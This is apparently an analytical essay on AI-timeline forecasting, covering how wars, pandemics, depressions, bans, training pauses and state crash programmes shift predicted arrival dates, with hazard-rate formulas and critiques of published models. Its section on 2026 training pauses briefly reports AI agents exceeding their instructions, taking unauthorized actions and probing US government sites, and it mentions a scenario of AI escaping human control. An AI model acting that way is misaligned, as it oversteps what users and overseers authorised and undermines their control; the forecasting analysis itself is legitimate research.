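| Taiwan war fought for unrelated reasons | Little | Exogenous shock |
| Taiwan war fought over chips | Raises it | Omitted feedback |
| Export controls on chips | Mostly raises it | Omitted feedback |
| Ban after an AI accident | Raises it, perhaps until economies depend on AI | Omitted feedback |
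| State crash programme set off by a rival's progress | Raises it | Omitted feedback in two models, largely endogenous in the other two |
| Depression begun by falling AI investment | Raises it as the boom grows | Omitted feedback |

The fullest attempt to reason this way is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders broke the arrival of AGI into steps, several of which require avoiding a disruption, and estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. They therefore estimated the chance of war in a world already close to AGI, which may differ a lot from the chance of war in general. They concluded that such a world has a higher risk of disruption by regulation, war and engineered pandemics, and a lower risk from natural pandemics.

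They think natural outbreaks are becoming more common as people push into animal habitats, but that progress towards AGI will speed up vaccines and other countermeasures. AI progress can therefore shorten the expected delay from a natural pandemic without affecting the chance that one starts. Engineered pandemics do become more likely, because better AI and cheaper biotechnology help the people who would make one.

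A war over Taiwan could be a response to AI progress or have other causes. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, criticizes most AI forecasts for treating any such war as a war about AI. One published scenario has China blockading the island as late as 2034, and only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development. China also has reasons to act that are unrelated to AI. Its armed forces hope to be ready by 2027, its leaders may fear that slower growth and an ageing population will weaken the country later, and Xi Jinping is in his seventies and would probably like to take Taiwan in his lifetime. According to the post, there is a decent chance that war comes before either the American or Chinese government takes AGI seriously. It asks forecasters who leave out such shocks to say so and to estimate how likely the shocks are.

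Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe how progress toward AGI could itself cause a war. If an American company were close to cheap AGI, the leaders of China or Russia might expect to lose their export markets and military standing, and might have little time to act. So a forecaster needs two estimates for Taiwan, a steady yearly chance of a war over unification and a rising chance of a war over AI. They say that AI raises their estimate of severe war "substantially", but their figures suggest that it adds ten percentage points or less.

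The reason a government gives for a war wouldn't settle whether the war lies outside the model. China could cite a Taiwanese "provocation" as its reason for invading and still have chosen the year because of chips.

Governments restrict chip exports because they think AI matters, so tighter controls become more likely as AI improves. But according to the forum post, the US might loosen the controls, or hand over chipmaking technology, as part of a settlement over Taiwan, especially if its leaders don't yet see AGI coming. Even if the war had nothing to do with AI, the decision about controls could depend heavily on what leaders expect from AI.

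Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect regulation to become much more likely once computers can think and talk at falling cost, because people will fear for their jobs and governments for their security. They also say early AGI systems might themselves advise people to slow down. They still think it more likely than not that nobody will stall the technology, because it would benefit the economy so much. That benefit also grows as AI improves, so the chance of a ban might rise for some years and then fall.

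Their treatment of depressions is the weakest part of the scheme. They count one depression in about 200 years that slowed technology, and from this they derive a yearly chance that stays the same whether or not AI is booming. That record may be a fair guide to banking crises, but it includes no slump that began with a collapse in spending on AI data centres, and such a collapse would do more damage the bigger the boom.

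When AI investment and the wider economy fall together, the forecaster also has to work out which fell first. Economists have had the same trouble with uncertainty, which rises in recessions and could be a cause or a result of them. Ludvigson, Ma and Ng (2015), in *Uncertainty and Business Cycles*, found that sharp rises in uncertainty about the wider economy during recessions are often a response to falling output. If a banking crisis cuts off AI funding, the crisis is an exogenous shock, but if investors abandon AI because its products disappoint them, and the economy follows, the depression is feedback that the model omitted.

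### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 several restrictions on AI development took effect, which makes it possible to try the question on real events.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own training after AI agents went beyond their instructions. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was slowing much of its model development and had paused training on its next generation of models, according to Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. Anthropic paused only some higher-risk training exercises, for several weeks. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models again in September and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

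Anthropic also delayed the start of training for a new base model by more than a month, this time to guard better against theft. It disclosed the delay in its IPO filing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, saying the system wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised. The company released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

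OpenAI's own explanation implies that these pauses would have been less likely with weaker AI. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that capabilities are "rapidly accelerating" and that it is pausing training and holding back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This explanation deserves some suspicion, since companies like to present their pauses as prudence. But Anthropic warned prospective investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, so they do seem to be costly. The pauses count as omitted feedback in all four models, because none of them slows AI progress when AI becomes harder to control.

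More capable AI won't necessarily mean longer pauses. OpenAI used teams of its own agents to look for weaknesses in the environments meant to contain them, and better agents might speed up that work.

Whether a training pause is a surprise affects how to enter it in the model. Anthropic had said that it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety rules, so its first pause presumably surprised even the company (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Later pauses won't be surprises, since OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Expected pauses are easier to treat as a slightly lower growth rate than as a series of shocks.

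If training pauses stopped all growth in effective compute for four weeks of every year, a system due in six years would arrive in about six and a half. The true effect is probably much smaller, because the models track the largest training run anywhere and rivals can keep training. A growth rate measured over a period that includes 2026 already reflects that year's pauses. Unlike the pauses, the shelved release delayed the use of a system, not the training run whose date these models estimate.

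Texas is a different sort of case. On 3 August its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's power grid and halted approvals until the audit was complete, as Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, reported. Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, gives the size of the queue. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figure, all the power plants in the United States generate about 500 gigawatts, so developers had asked one state for nearly as much electricity as the whole country produces. (Surely not all of those projects will go ahead.)

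The audit covers power, water, tax incentives and effects on neighbourhoods, none of which depends on how capable the systems in the data centres are. But the audit does depend on how much companies want to spend on the data centres. The question therefore has to cover funding as well as capability. A reader who asked only about capability would have classed the Texas order as an exogenous shock.

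Opposition to data centres grew across Texas all year. On 3 November Abbott lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The state's environmental regulator resumed reviewing data-centre permits that month. Hinojosa takes office in January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, but under Ramey's definition the news of a likely moratorium arrived on election night. Developers who believe her promise can immediately start looking for sites in other states, so one state's moratorium should have little effect on the largest training run unless many other states copy it.

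At the national level, competition with China discourages restrictions. In September President Trump agreed with Xi to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. If that attitude lasts, further AI progress could make company pauses and local restrictions more common while making a national ban less likely. Because these could move in opposite directions, "regulation" is too broad a category to have one probability.

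### A probability that rises with progress

Forecasters usually turn a base rate into a forecast by assuming a constant yearly probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do this to convert estimates of engineered pandemics over a century into estimates over 20 years, and call the assumption "doubtless wrong, but hopefully not too wrong". The size of the error depends on how strongly AI affects the event's probability.

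Take the earlier example, in which the largest run has to gain 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute and gains one a year. Suppose the chance of a worldwide ban is 1% in the first year and doubles with each order of magnitude, reaching 32% in the sixth. (The numbers are invented.) The probability of getting through all six years without a ban is:

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84 × 0.68 = 0.49

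The chance of a ban before arrival is 51%. A forecaster who applied the first year's 1% chance to every year would estimate 6%.

Raising the constant doesn't solve the problem. A flat 11% a year gives about the right total, but it implies a 30% chance of a ban within the first three years, whereas the rising probabilities imply 7%. The forecaster would discount the early years too much and the later years too little.

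The chance of a ban also depends on the pace of AI progress. If effective compute grew by 2 orders of magnitude a year, the world would pass through the same levels in half the time, and the chance of a ban within three years would be about 30% instead of 7%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to cut their estimates of derailment substantially, since there is less time for things to go wrong. That advice is sound for a natural pandemic, but it can badly mislead for a ban provoked by AI, because a short timeline packs the most alarming progress into those few years. In the fast case, someone who applied today's 1% annual risk to all three years would estimate a 3% chance of a ban instead of about 30%.

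When a model simulates many futures, as Epoch's Direct Approach does, it is better to apply the probability of a ban inside each future and raise it as AI progresses, so that futures with rapid progress face an early risk of a ban. Subtracting the same allowance for a ban from every year of the finished curve treats fast and slow futures alike. For events such as natural pandemics, the model can use the same yearly probability in every future.

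### Inside one model, outside another

Ramey remarks that a geopolitical event that is a primitive shock in an economist's model might be an endogenous response in a political scientist's. The four timeline models also differ in whether they treat a given event as a shock or a response.

Suppose a government starts a crash programme because a rival's AI has improved. In Cotra's model and the Direct Approach, budgets don't respond to what AI can do, so the programme lies outside both models and the reader has to add it, with a probability that rises as AI improves. Davidson's model largely accounts for such a programme once wake-up has happened, and GATE's planner already spends more than any government has proposed.

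Whether a government AI programme lies outside the model also depends on its cause. The forum post on Taiwan suggests that leaders might recognise the importance of AGI during a war that began for other reasons, and start secret "Manhattan Projects". In that case, an exogenous war would bring forward a response that Davidson's model normally generates itself.

Finding the right variable in a model isn't enough to establish that the model covers a recession. Davidson's model and GATE both calculate world output, including AI's contribution to it, but by default they don't cover a crash in AI investment. Although investment rises in response to AI success, neither model includes the feedback that would cut investment after disappointing results.

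### Is anything really exogenous?

One objection is that almost no event would count as outside the model if the question were taken strictly. Ramey observes in a footnote that a war might have been caused by something like rainfall, in which case the rainfall is the shock. AI spending now affects electricity supply, share prices and at least one governor's race. It probably also affects military budgets, and through them the chance of a war that nobody thinks is about AI. Even natural pandemics aren't wholly independent of AI, since it might help doctors spot an outbreak before it spreads.

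A forecaster can still use a constant probability for an event that isn't strictly independent of AI progress. The probability needs to vary only if keeping it constant would distort the forecast, which depends on how large AI's effect is compared with everything else the forecaster doesn't know. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found estimates of a conflict over Taiwan within 15 years that ran from 36% to 71%. If AI shifted the chance of a war over unification by two or three percentage points, the shift would be too small to detect against a disagreement that wide, so a constant probability is adequate. In the invented example of a ban, the probability has to vary, because the yearly chance rose from 1% to 32%, far more than any reasonable uncertainty about the starting figure.

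A forecaster who can't tell whether export controls respond strongly to AI can run the forecast twice, once with a constant probability of controls and once with a rising one, and compare the dates. If the dates are a few months apart, the forecaster can use either version without settling the question.

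## Adding delays: how likely, how long, and what they do to the date

A forecaster who treats an event as outside the model also needs to estimate how likely it is in any given year and how many years of progress would be lost if it happened.

### The procedure

1. Pick an event narrow enough to have a probability. "A war that closes Taiwan's chip plants" will do, while "geopolitical trouble" won't.
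2. Estimate its yearly probability, either as a constant or as a number that rises with AI progress.
3. Estimate which inputs it cuts, how far and for how long.
4. Recompute the whole distribution, not just the middle of it.

In a model that simulates many futures, the fourth step is a small change to the program. For each year of each future, the program draws a random number to decide whether the event starts. If it does, the program lowers the growth of the affected inputs for as long as the event lasts. The program then finds the arrival year as before. Events that start after arrival don't affect the arrival year.

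An event usually delays progress by fewer years than it lasts, because some inputs keep improving. The delay also depends on the model. For example, a five-year freeze in training budgets pushes back the Direct Approach's date but not Cotra's median.

### Two formulas

Simple formulas give a good idea of what the simulation will show. Let h be the hazard rate, and divide each year into n short periods. The chance of a shock in any one period is h/n, so the chance of getting through T years without one is (1 − h/n)^(nT). As the periods get shorter, this approaches

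chance of no shock in T years = exp(−hT)

Now suppose that arrival needs T years of normal progress and that each shock stops progress for D years on average. During those T working years the expected number of shocks is hT, and each adds D years. The mean arrival time is therefore

T + hT × D = T(1 + hD)

The second formula assumes that no new shock begins during the delay from an earlier one. Dropping that assumption gives T/(1 − hD), which is nearly the same when hD is small.

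With a 2% annual hazard and five years lost per shock, hD is 0.1, so each decade of normal progress takes eleven years on average. The table applies this to systems due in exactly 10 years and exactly 32 years, the latter being the time from Cotra's 2020 draft to her median of 2052.

| Arrival without shocks | Chance of no shock | Median with shocks | Mean with shocks | 90th percentile with shocks |
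|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 82% | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| 32 years | 53% | 32 | 35.2 | 42 |

Neither median moves, because in both cases the system is more likely than not to arrive on time. The mean moves because it includes the futures with delays, and the 90th percentile moves because it falls among those futures. At this hazard rate, the possibility of delay shifts the median of a fixed-date forecast only if the date is more than about 35 years away.

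T should run from the day of the calculation, not the day the forecast was published. By late 2026 Cotra's median was about 26 years away, and using that shorter T raises the chance of no shock from 53% to 59%.

### When the date was uncertain to begin with

Real forecasts give a spread of dates, and then the median does move. Take a forecast that gives advanced AI the same 6.7% chance of arriving every year until it arrives. Its median is 10 years and its mean is 14.4, because some futures take very long. Adding the same shocks gives:

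| | Without shocks | With shocks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0 years | 10.9 years | +0.9 |
| Mean | 14.4 years | 15.9 years | +1.4 |
| 90th percentile | 33.2 years | 36.8 years | +3.6 |

Each point on the curve moves later by roughly a tenth of its distance from today. If AI takes 33 years, a delay has about three times as many years in which to occur as if AI takes 10, so the late dates move furthest and the mean moves with them. By the same rule, Cotra's median moves from 2052 to about 2055. Her forecast has no mean, because it leaves a 22% chance that TAI comes after 2100 or never.

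The spread of delays matters as well as their average. Suppose nine wars in ten delay progress by one year and the tenth delays it by 41. The average delay is still five years, and a system due in 10 years still arrives after 11 on average, but the 90th percentile falls from 15 years to 11. Most of the expected delay now comes from the few futures with a 41-year delay. Someone planning for the likeliest dates could almost ignore the shock, but it would matter to someone asking whether AI will arrive by 2060.

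A shock that ends AI development for good has no finite D, so the second formula can't be used. The first formula still works. If the yearly chance of such a shock is 0.2%, a system due in 32 years has a 6% chance of never arriving.

Shorter timelines make the omission matter less. The Direct Approach's current median of 2029 is about three years away. With a 2% hazard there is a 94% chance of no shock before then, and the mean slips by under four months. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* makes the same point in reverse. When many people expected an AI takeoff around 2027, forecasters could reasonably ignore a war that had nothing to do with AI. The possibility became much more relevant once some of the same people moved their medians into the 2030s. (Bans that AI progress provokes are the exception.)

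### How often wars, pandemics and depressions happen

The historical record gives a first guess at h. If a forecast gives probability p over n years, the matching hazard is −ln(1 − p)/n.

| Event | Record or forecast | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| War between great powers | Two world wars since 1900, or three wars counting Korea | 1.6% or 2.4% |
| Pandemic | Influenza in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and covid-19 | 4% |
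| Depression that slows technology | One in about 200 years, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' count | 0.5% |
| Conflict over Taiwan | 36% to 71% within 15 years, in forecasts they collected | 3% to 8% |
| Invasion of Taiwan in 2028 or 2029 | Prices on Manifold, a prediction market | About 10% |

Records this short can't give precise rates. Two world wars in 126 years would be unsurprising at any true rate between about 0.3% and 5% a year, so the 2% in the worked example is a reasonable but uncertain central figure for a great-power war.

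The table also counts events that did not slow AI. The covid-19 pandemic was among the worst in a century, but training runs kept growing through it. A forecaster who uses the 4% for pandemics should therefore pair it with a small D, probably well under a year. Another option is to count only pandemics bad enough to close laboratories and chip plants for long periods, which are much rarer but cause longer delays. Combining the frequency of all pandemics with the damage of the worst one would overstate the expected delay.

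The Manifold figure comes from two prices reported in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*: 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% for one before 2030. Together they imply a 19% chance that China invades in 2028 or 2029 if it hasn't already. Manifold's users bet play money, and the post's author thought 22% was a bit high and had bet against it. But the prices probably leave out blockades and smaller conflicts, which had higher odds in other markets.

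### What losing Taiwan's chip plants would cost

According to the same post, a shooting war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip manufacturing, whichever side does it. The post cites two very different estimates of the damage. In one, other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

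In the compute-centric slide deck, physical compute supplies 0.6 of the 1.0 orders of magnitude gained each year. At those rates, if the war stops growth in physical compute but algorithmic progress continues, a 20-month gap delays the date by one year and a 15-year gap delays it by nine. If algorithmic research also stops for lack of chips to experiment on, the delay is the full 20 months or 15 years.

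The second formula needs a correction here, because it allows for the same shock to happen again and again, and Taiwan's plants can hardly be lost twice within one forecast. For a one-off event the expected delay is D(1 − exp(−hT)). For a system due in 10 years it comes to:

| Chance per year of losing the plants | If the loss costs one year | If it costs nine |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 months | 1.6 years |
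| 5% | 5 months | 3.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 5.7 years |

Going from the lowest probability to the highest multiplies the delay by three and a half, while going from the mild estimate to the severe one multiplies it by nine. For an AI forecast, it would therefore be more useful to know how long the rest of the world would need to replace Taiwan's chip plants than whether China will attack, which is the focus of most public argument.

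I wouldn't give the 15-year estimate much weight. It seems reasonable to expect governments to spend whatever it took to rebuild an industry their armies depend on. The United States would still have TSMC's factory in Arizona and whatever Intel could make, and according to the post, Chinese plants would survive a war that isn't mainly about AI. A company could also keep enlarging its training runs for a while by taking chips away from other work, which might completely hide a 20-month gap.

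A conflict would not necessarily destroy the plants. China might blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands to win concessions, and a settlement could leave the plants running. The probability in the table's first column is therefore lower than the market's probability of a conflict. But a war in which both governments came to see AI as decisive could also bring attacks on data centres, and the post suggests that mutual sabotage might delay AGI significantly.

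### Five ways to be derailed

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the probability of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The last five of their ten steps each require avoiding one kind of "derailment", an event that would push arrival past 2043, and they estimated each kind separately. The right-hand column converts each estimate into a constant hazard over 20 years.

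| Derailment by | Chance of escaping it | Equivalent hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | 1.8% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.5% |
| War | 70% | 1.8% |
| Pandemic | 90% | 0.5% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 0.3% |
| Any of the five | 38% | 4.9% |

The derailment probabilities for war and depression are lower than the chances of a conflict over Taiwan or a depression, because an event counts as a derailment only if it is serious enough to make the world miss the deadline. The paper's count of depressions implies about a 10% chance of one in 20 years, so a 5% chance of derailment means that half of all depressions would be that severe.

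The 38% chance of escaping every disruption accounts for little of the paper's low final estimate. The five technical steps alone multiply to 1.06%: inventing the algorithms (60%), getting AI to learn faster than people (40%), making it cheap to run (16%), building good robots (60%) and expanding the supply of chips and power (46%). Multiplying by 38% gives the published 0.4%.

The technical steps therefore cut the probability by a factor of 94 and the shocks cut it by a factor of 2.7, so the shocks account for about 18% of the total reduction on a logarithmic scale. If the world were certain to avoid all five derailments, the paper's estimate would still be about 1%, so the "less than 1%" in its title depends only slightly on wars and bans. Readers who think AGI by 2043 is likely disagree mainly with the probabilities for the technical steps.

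### Objections to the chain, and the replies

Many critics in the forum discussion *transformative agi by 2043 is less than 1 likely* objected to multiplying ten estimates. One cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's "multiple stage fallacy," the argument that listing enough stages can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen, because people overlook alternative routes and treat related stages as independent. Another commenter replied that the supposed fallacy rested on two examples, and that businesses successfully multiply through stages when they estimate how many website visitors will buy something.

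The authors acknowledged the risk and agreed that their technical factors were "massively correlated". They said their conditional estimates already allowed for the correlation, and that their 46% for chips and power would otherwise have been much lower. They asked critics to name the missing routes or supply their own probabilities.

Multiplying is the right way to combine the five derailments. Any one of them is enough to miss the deadline, and the probability of escaping all five is the product of the five figures, provided each figure is conditional on escaping the earlier derailments. This condition matters because shocks come in clusters. If the other four derailments happened only in futures that also had a derailing war, the chance of escaping all five would be 70% instead of 38%.

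Another commenter pointed out that anyone can add to the list, for example with the collapse of American democracy or AI systems that disable the power grid, and suggested estimating a single probability that something stalls progress. That is good advice for the small risks. People rarely write down a probability below 1% a year, so listing many rare events separately can overstate the total risk. Ten independent events at 1% a year each give a 63% chance of at least one shock within a decade. The large risks still need separate estimates, since a ban and a chip war change different inputs.

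A more technical objection came from a critic who argued that if the technical steps have only a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, any success would probably come just before the deadline, leaving hardly any time for a derailment afterwards. The authors answered that derailments come before transformative AGI, not after it, and that their figures give the chance of a derailment in a world otherwise on course to meet the deadline. The critic then pointed out that such a world would have expanded chip production enormously. The critic thought a 30% chance of derailment by war was reasonable if chipmaking stayed concentrated in Taiwan, but not if production had spread. The authors called this a great criticism and said they might have anchored too much on where factories are today. Increasing the chance of avoiding derailment by war from 70% to 90% would raise their final estimate from 0.40%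 to 0.51%.

A commenter also disputed their estimate for depressions. Looking at past financial crises, the commenter found no slowdown in scientific papers, patent applications, the number of researchers, the adoption of information technology, AI training runs, datasets or the strength of chess programs. The commenter thought that perhaps one crisis in ten would seriously derail AGI, not one in two. The evidence is fair for the years it covers, but training runs were cheap then. The commenter conceded that a fall in capital spending might start to matter once the leading models became extremely expensive, which they had by 2026.

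The objection that changed the numbers most was that the list contains only bad luck. The same critic who had raised the order of events proposed adding "rerailments", extreme events that put a world which would have missed the deadline back on course to meet it. The opposite of a depression might be one. With three of them at 5% each, the critic calculated:

chance of a rerailment = 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 14%

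AGI by 2043 = 0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 = 14.2%

The estimate rises more than thirtyfold because the derailments apply to the 1% of worlds that are on course and the rerailments to the other 99%. Even if each rerailment had only a 1% chance, the total would be about 3.3%. The authors accepted the point, saying that they hadn't explicitly given such scenarios any probability and that doing so was "very reasonable".

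I think 14.2% is too high because it rests on the assumption that any rerailment is enough to close any gap. An event that brings AI forward by five years helps only worlds that would have missed the deadline by less than five. The critic anticipated this objection and granted that, on the paper's numbers, most worlds miss by decades. A distribution over years avoids the problem because each event shifts the arrival date in every future by some number of years, instead of switching that future between success and failure. It can also represent an event that might either speed up or delay AI. One commenter gave perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make AGI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the war came before about 2030.

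The critic also said that in most conversations about AI risk, they would leave regulation out of the forecast, because the purpose is to say what will happen if nobody acts. A forecast meant to persuade a legislature to pass a law shouldn't already include that law, though a forecast for an investor should.

### Can shocks explain 28% against 2%?

The discussion under Barnett's 2023 essay offers a check on the size of an allowance for shocks. A reader pointed out that Davidson's model, run with a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP, gave a 28% chance of full automation before 2030, while Barnett gave TAI a 2% chance by the same date. Barnett attributed the difference mainly to the delays and disasters that the model leaves out.

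The reader thought delays could explain much of the difference between the two medians, but not a fourteenfold difference in the probability for 2030. Even if AI "goes wild" within seven years, the reader argued, there should be at least a 20% chance of no significant coordinated delay, regulation or outside shock. Multiplying gives

0.28 × 0.20 = 0.056

so shocks alone can't push the probability below 5.6%. This is a floor, because it assumes that any serious delay rules out arrival before 2030, when a delay of six months would often leave enough time.

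A 20% chance of no serious delay over seven years is also a pessimistic assumption, since it implies a one-in-five chance of serious delay each year. For shocks alone to reduce 28% to 2%, that yearly chance would have to be 31%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who are not optimists, estimate the chance of any of the five derailments at 4.9% a year, which would reduce 28% only to about 20%.

The reader gave two more reasons for a higher figure. If AI speeds up AI research inside a few companies before it spreads through the economy, the usual rules on products and workplaces may not slow it much. Doubt about the model also ought to raise a probability as low as 2%, since the model could be wrong in either direction.

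Barnett called the argument about the fourteenfold gap reasonable and said he should probably have put 3–6% on TAI before 2030. He changed the published curve to 5%, then to 7%, and eventually to 18%. The 18% overstates how much his view changed, because the sliders accounted for much of the increase and he thought the resulting curve put too much probability on the earliest years.

The same arithmetic suggests how much of the nine-year gap between Barnett's conditional date of about 2036 and his overall median of 2045 comes from shocks. The conditional date was 13 years away when he wrote. For shocks alone to explain the gap, hD would have to be about 0.7, or seven years lost to disasters and regulation for every ten years of normal progress. With Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' combined hazard and five years lost per shock, hD is about 0.24 and the delay is a little over three years. On those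 assumptions, shocks account for roughly a third of the gap, and the rest reflects Barnett's doubts about the model and the time needed to deploy a finished system.

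## Adding accelerations: crash programmes and wartime mobilization

A crash programme enters the formula T = (R − C) / g the same way as a war, with the sign reversed. A tenfold rise in spending on the largest run raises C by one order of magnitude and brings arrival forward by 1/g years, as much as losing an order of magnitude would delay it. That gain is one year when g is 1 and 1.8 years when g is 0.56. The midpoints of the older Direct Approach ranges that Hadshar lists, plus about 0.2 for better chips, give a g of roughly 0.8, so the gain is a little over a year.

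The gain lasts only if spending stays at ten times its old path. The table uses the earlier example, with a gap of 6 orders of magnitude and growth of 1 order of magnitude a year, half of it from spending.

| What happens to spending | Years until arrival |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 6 |
| Jumps tenfold next year and keeps that lead | 5 |
| Jumps tenfold next year, then stalls until the old path catches up in year four | 6 |
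| Grows twice as fast until arrival | 4 |

The scenario in the last row is harder to achieve than it looks. If the largest run costs $1 billion today, spending that grows tenfold a year reaches $10 trillion in year four, nearly a third of American GDP. A government would hit a spending limit long before that, and the level of that limit would then determine the forecast date.

An early jump in spending doesn't by itself move the 2052 median in Cotra's model, because the model caps spending at 1% of GDP. Raising the cap to 10% moves the median to about 2048. Raising it further has no effect, because spending that doubles every two years is still below 10% of GDP in 2048. An earlier median requires faster spending growth as well as a higher cap.

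### What a state project could train

Epoch AI's 2025 study of a US government AI project, by Arden Berg and Anson Ho, assumes that the government starts the project, pools the private sector's AI chips and spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. The Manhattan Project's share was 0.4%, equivalent to about $122 billion a year, and Apollo's was 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

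Berg and Ho estimated how large the training run could be in two ways. First, they assumed three years of spending at Apollo's rate, with 80% of the money going to hardware and chips improving by 30% a year. Running that hardware for 100 days at 40% utilisation gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Second, they extrapolated NVIDIA's sales to American companies and put all of those chips into one project, which gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s (a widely used NVIDIA AI chip) and about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their headline figure, 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, lies between the two. It depends on Apollo's budget, since the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would buy only half as much compute.

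The two methods agree because Apollo-scale spending is about what companies were on course to spend anyway. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from pooling chips. The second calculation assumes that every AI chip in the country is used for one training run for more than three months, leaving none for the companies and customers who normally use them. A government might order that in wartime, but in peacetime many businesses would object.

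Electricity looked manageable. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act, which it invoked more than 100 times during the covid-19 pandemic, to give the project's orders priority. Berg and Ho worried more about steps that more money can't speed up, such as the trial runs engineers do before a big scale-up. They did not account for the rise in chip prices that such a large purchase would cause.

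They conclude that the project would put compute about two years ahead of schedule. At the slide deck's growth rates, AI would then arrive only about 1.2 years sooner, because two years of growth in physical compute is 1.2 orders of magnitude and total effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. The gain would be larger if the extra chips also sped up research on algorithms.

### How much is left for a state to add

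Companies have since overtaken the megaprojects. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 and expect $720–740 billion for the whole year, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Apollo's *How Much Is $646 Billion?*, a note from the investment firm rather than the space agency, equates an earlier and lower forecast with about 2% of US GDP. On that basis the four companies are now spending about 2.3%, three times the space programme's peak share and nearly six times the Manhattan Project's. (The total includes some investment that has nothing to do with AI, and only a small part of it pays for any single training run.)

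If the government added $244 billion a year and the largest training run kept its usual share of the total, that run would grow by a third, or 0.12 orders of magnitude. If runs were already growing by one order of magnitude a year, AI would arrive about six weeks sooner.

A state can bring arrival forward more today by making rival companies merge their efforts than by spending its own money. Berg and Ho estimate that a merger would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five, even if the project kept using the same fraction of its chips for training. That would bring arrival forward by seven or eight months.

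The delay since 2025 has also shortened the lead that the state project Epoch described could gain. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, an ordinary company will reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP around the end of 2029. A state project that began in early 2027 and took as long as Berg and Ho allowed would reach that scale in mid-2029, only about six months earlier.

A government could spend far more than it did on Apollo. Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* puts American spending on the Second World War at 37.8% of GDP in 1944. But if AI investment rose to 10% of GDP, a little over four times what the four companies spend now, the increase would be only about 0.6 orders of magnitude, or roughly eight months.

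Private investors may use up some of that room. Railway building reached nearly 5% of GDP in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026), and a crash followed. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies will invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 and spend about $163 billion more than they take in. If lenders stopped covering that shortfall, a state programme might mainly replace the missing money. In a forecast, it would then shorten a delay rather than bring the original date forward.

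### Are shocks lopsided?

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, by Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comments on a scenario by Kokotajlo's group in which AI escapes human control in late 2027. Harms, whose institute warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks surprises such as firm regulation or the collapse of civilization could slow AI development more than surprises such as a hardware breakthrough could speed it up. He therefore regards late 2027 as roughly the most likely single date for the scenario's events, but puts the median around 2030 or 2031.

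Harms gives examples rather than a derivation, but part of his claim follows from arithmetic. If an event lasts L years and growth runs at m times its normal rate, then

years gained = L × (m − 1)

A complete halt (m = 0) for L years loses L years of progress, and gaining L years over the same period would require doubling the growth rate. At the slide deck's rates, Epoch's project reaches about 1.5 times the normal rate for two and a half years. The gain from an acceleration is also limited by the time remaining. If AI is three years away, an acceleration can bring it forward by at most three years, while a ban could delay it by thirty.

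Starting late reduces the effect of an acceleration but not of a halt. A two-year halt that begins a year before the forecast arrival date delays arrival by the full two years, but a state project that begins at the same point, at 1.5 times normal growth, brings it forward by only about four months.

The rest of the argument requires a reason why growth can't rise to three or four times its normal rate. The reasons usually proposed are limits on chip plants, power and talent.

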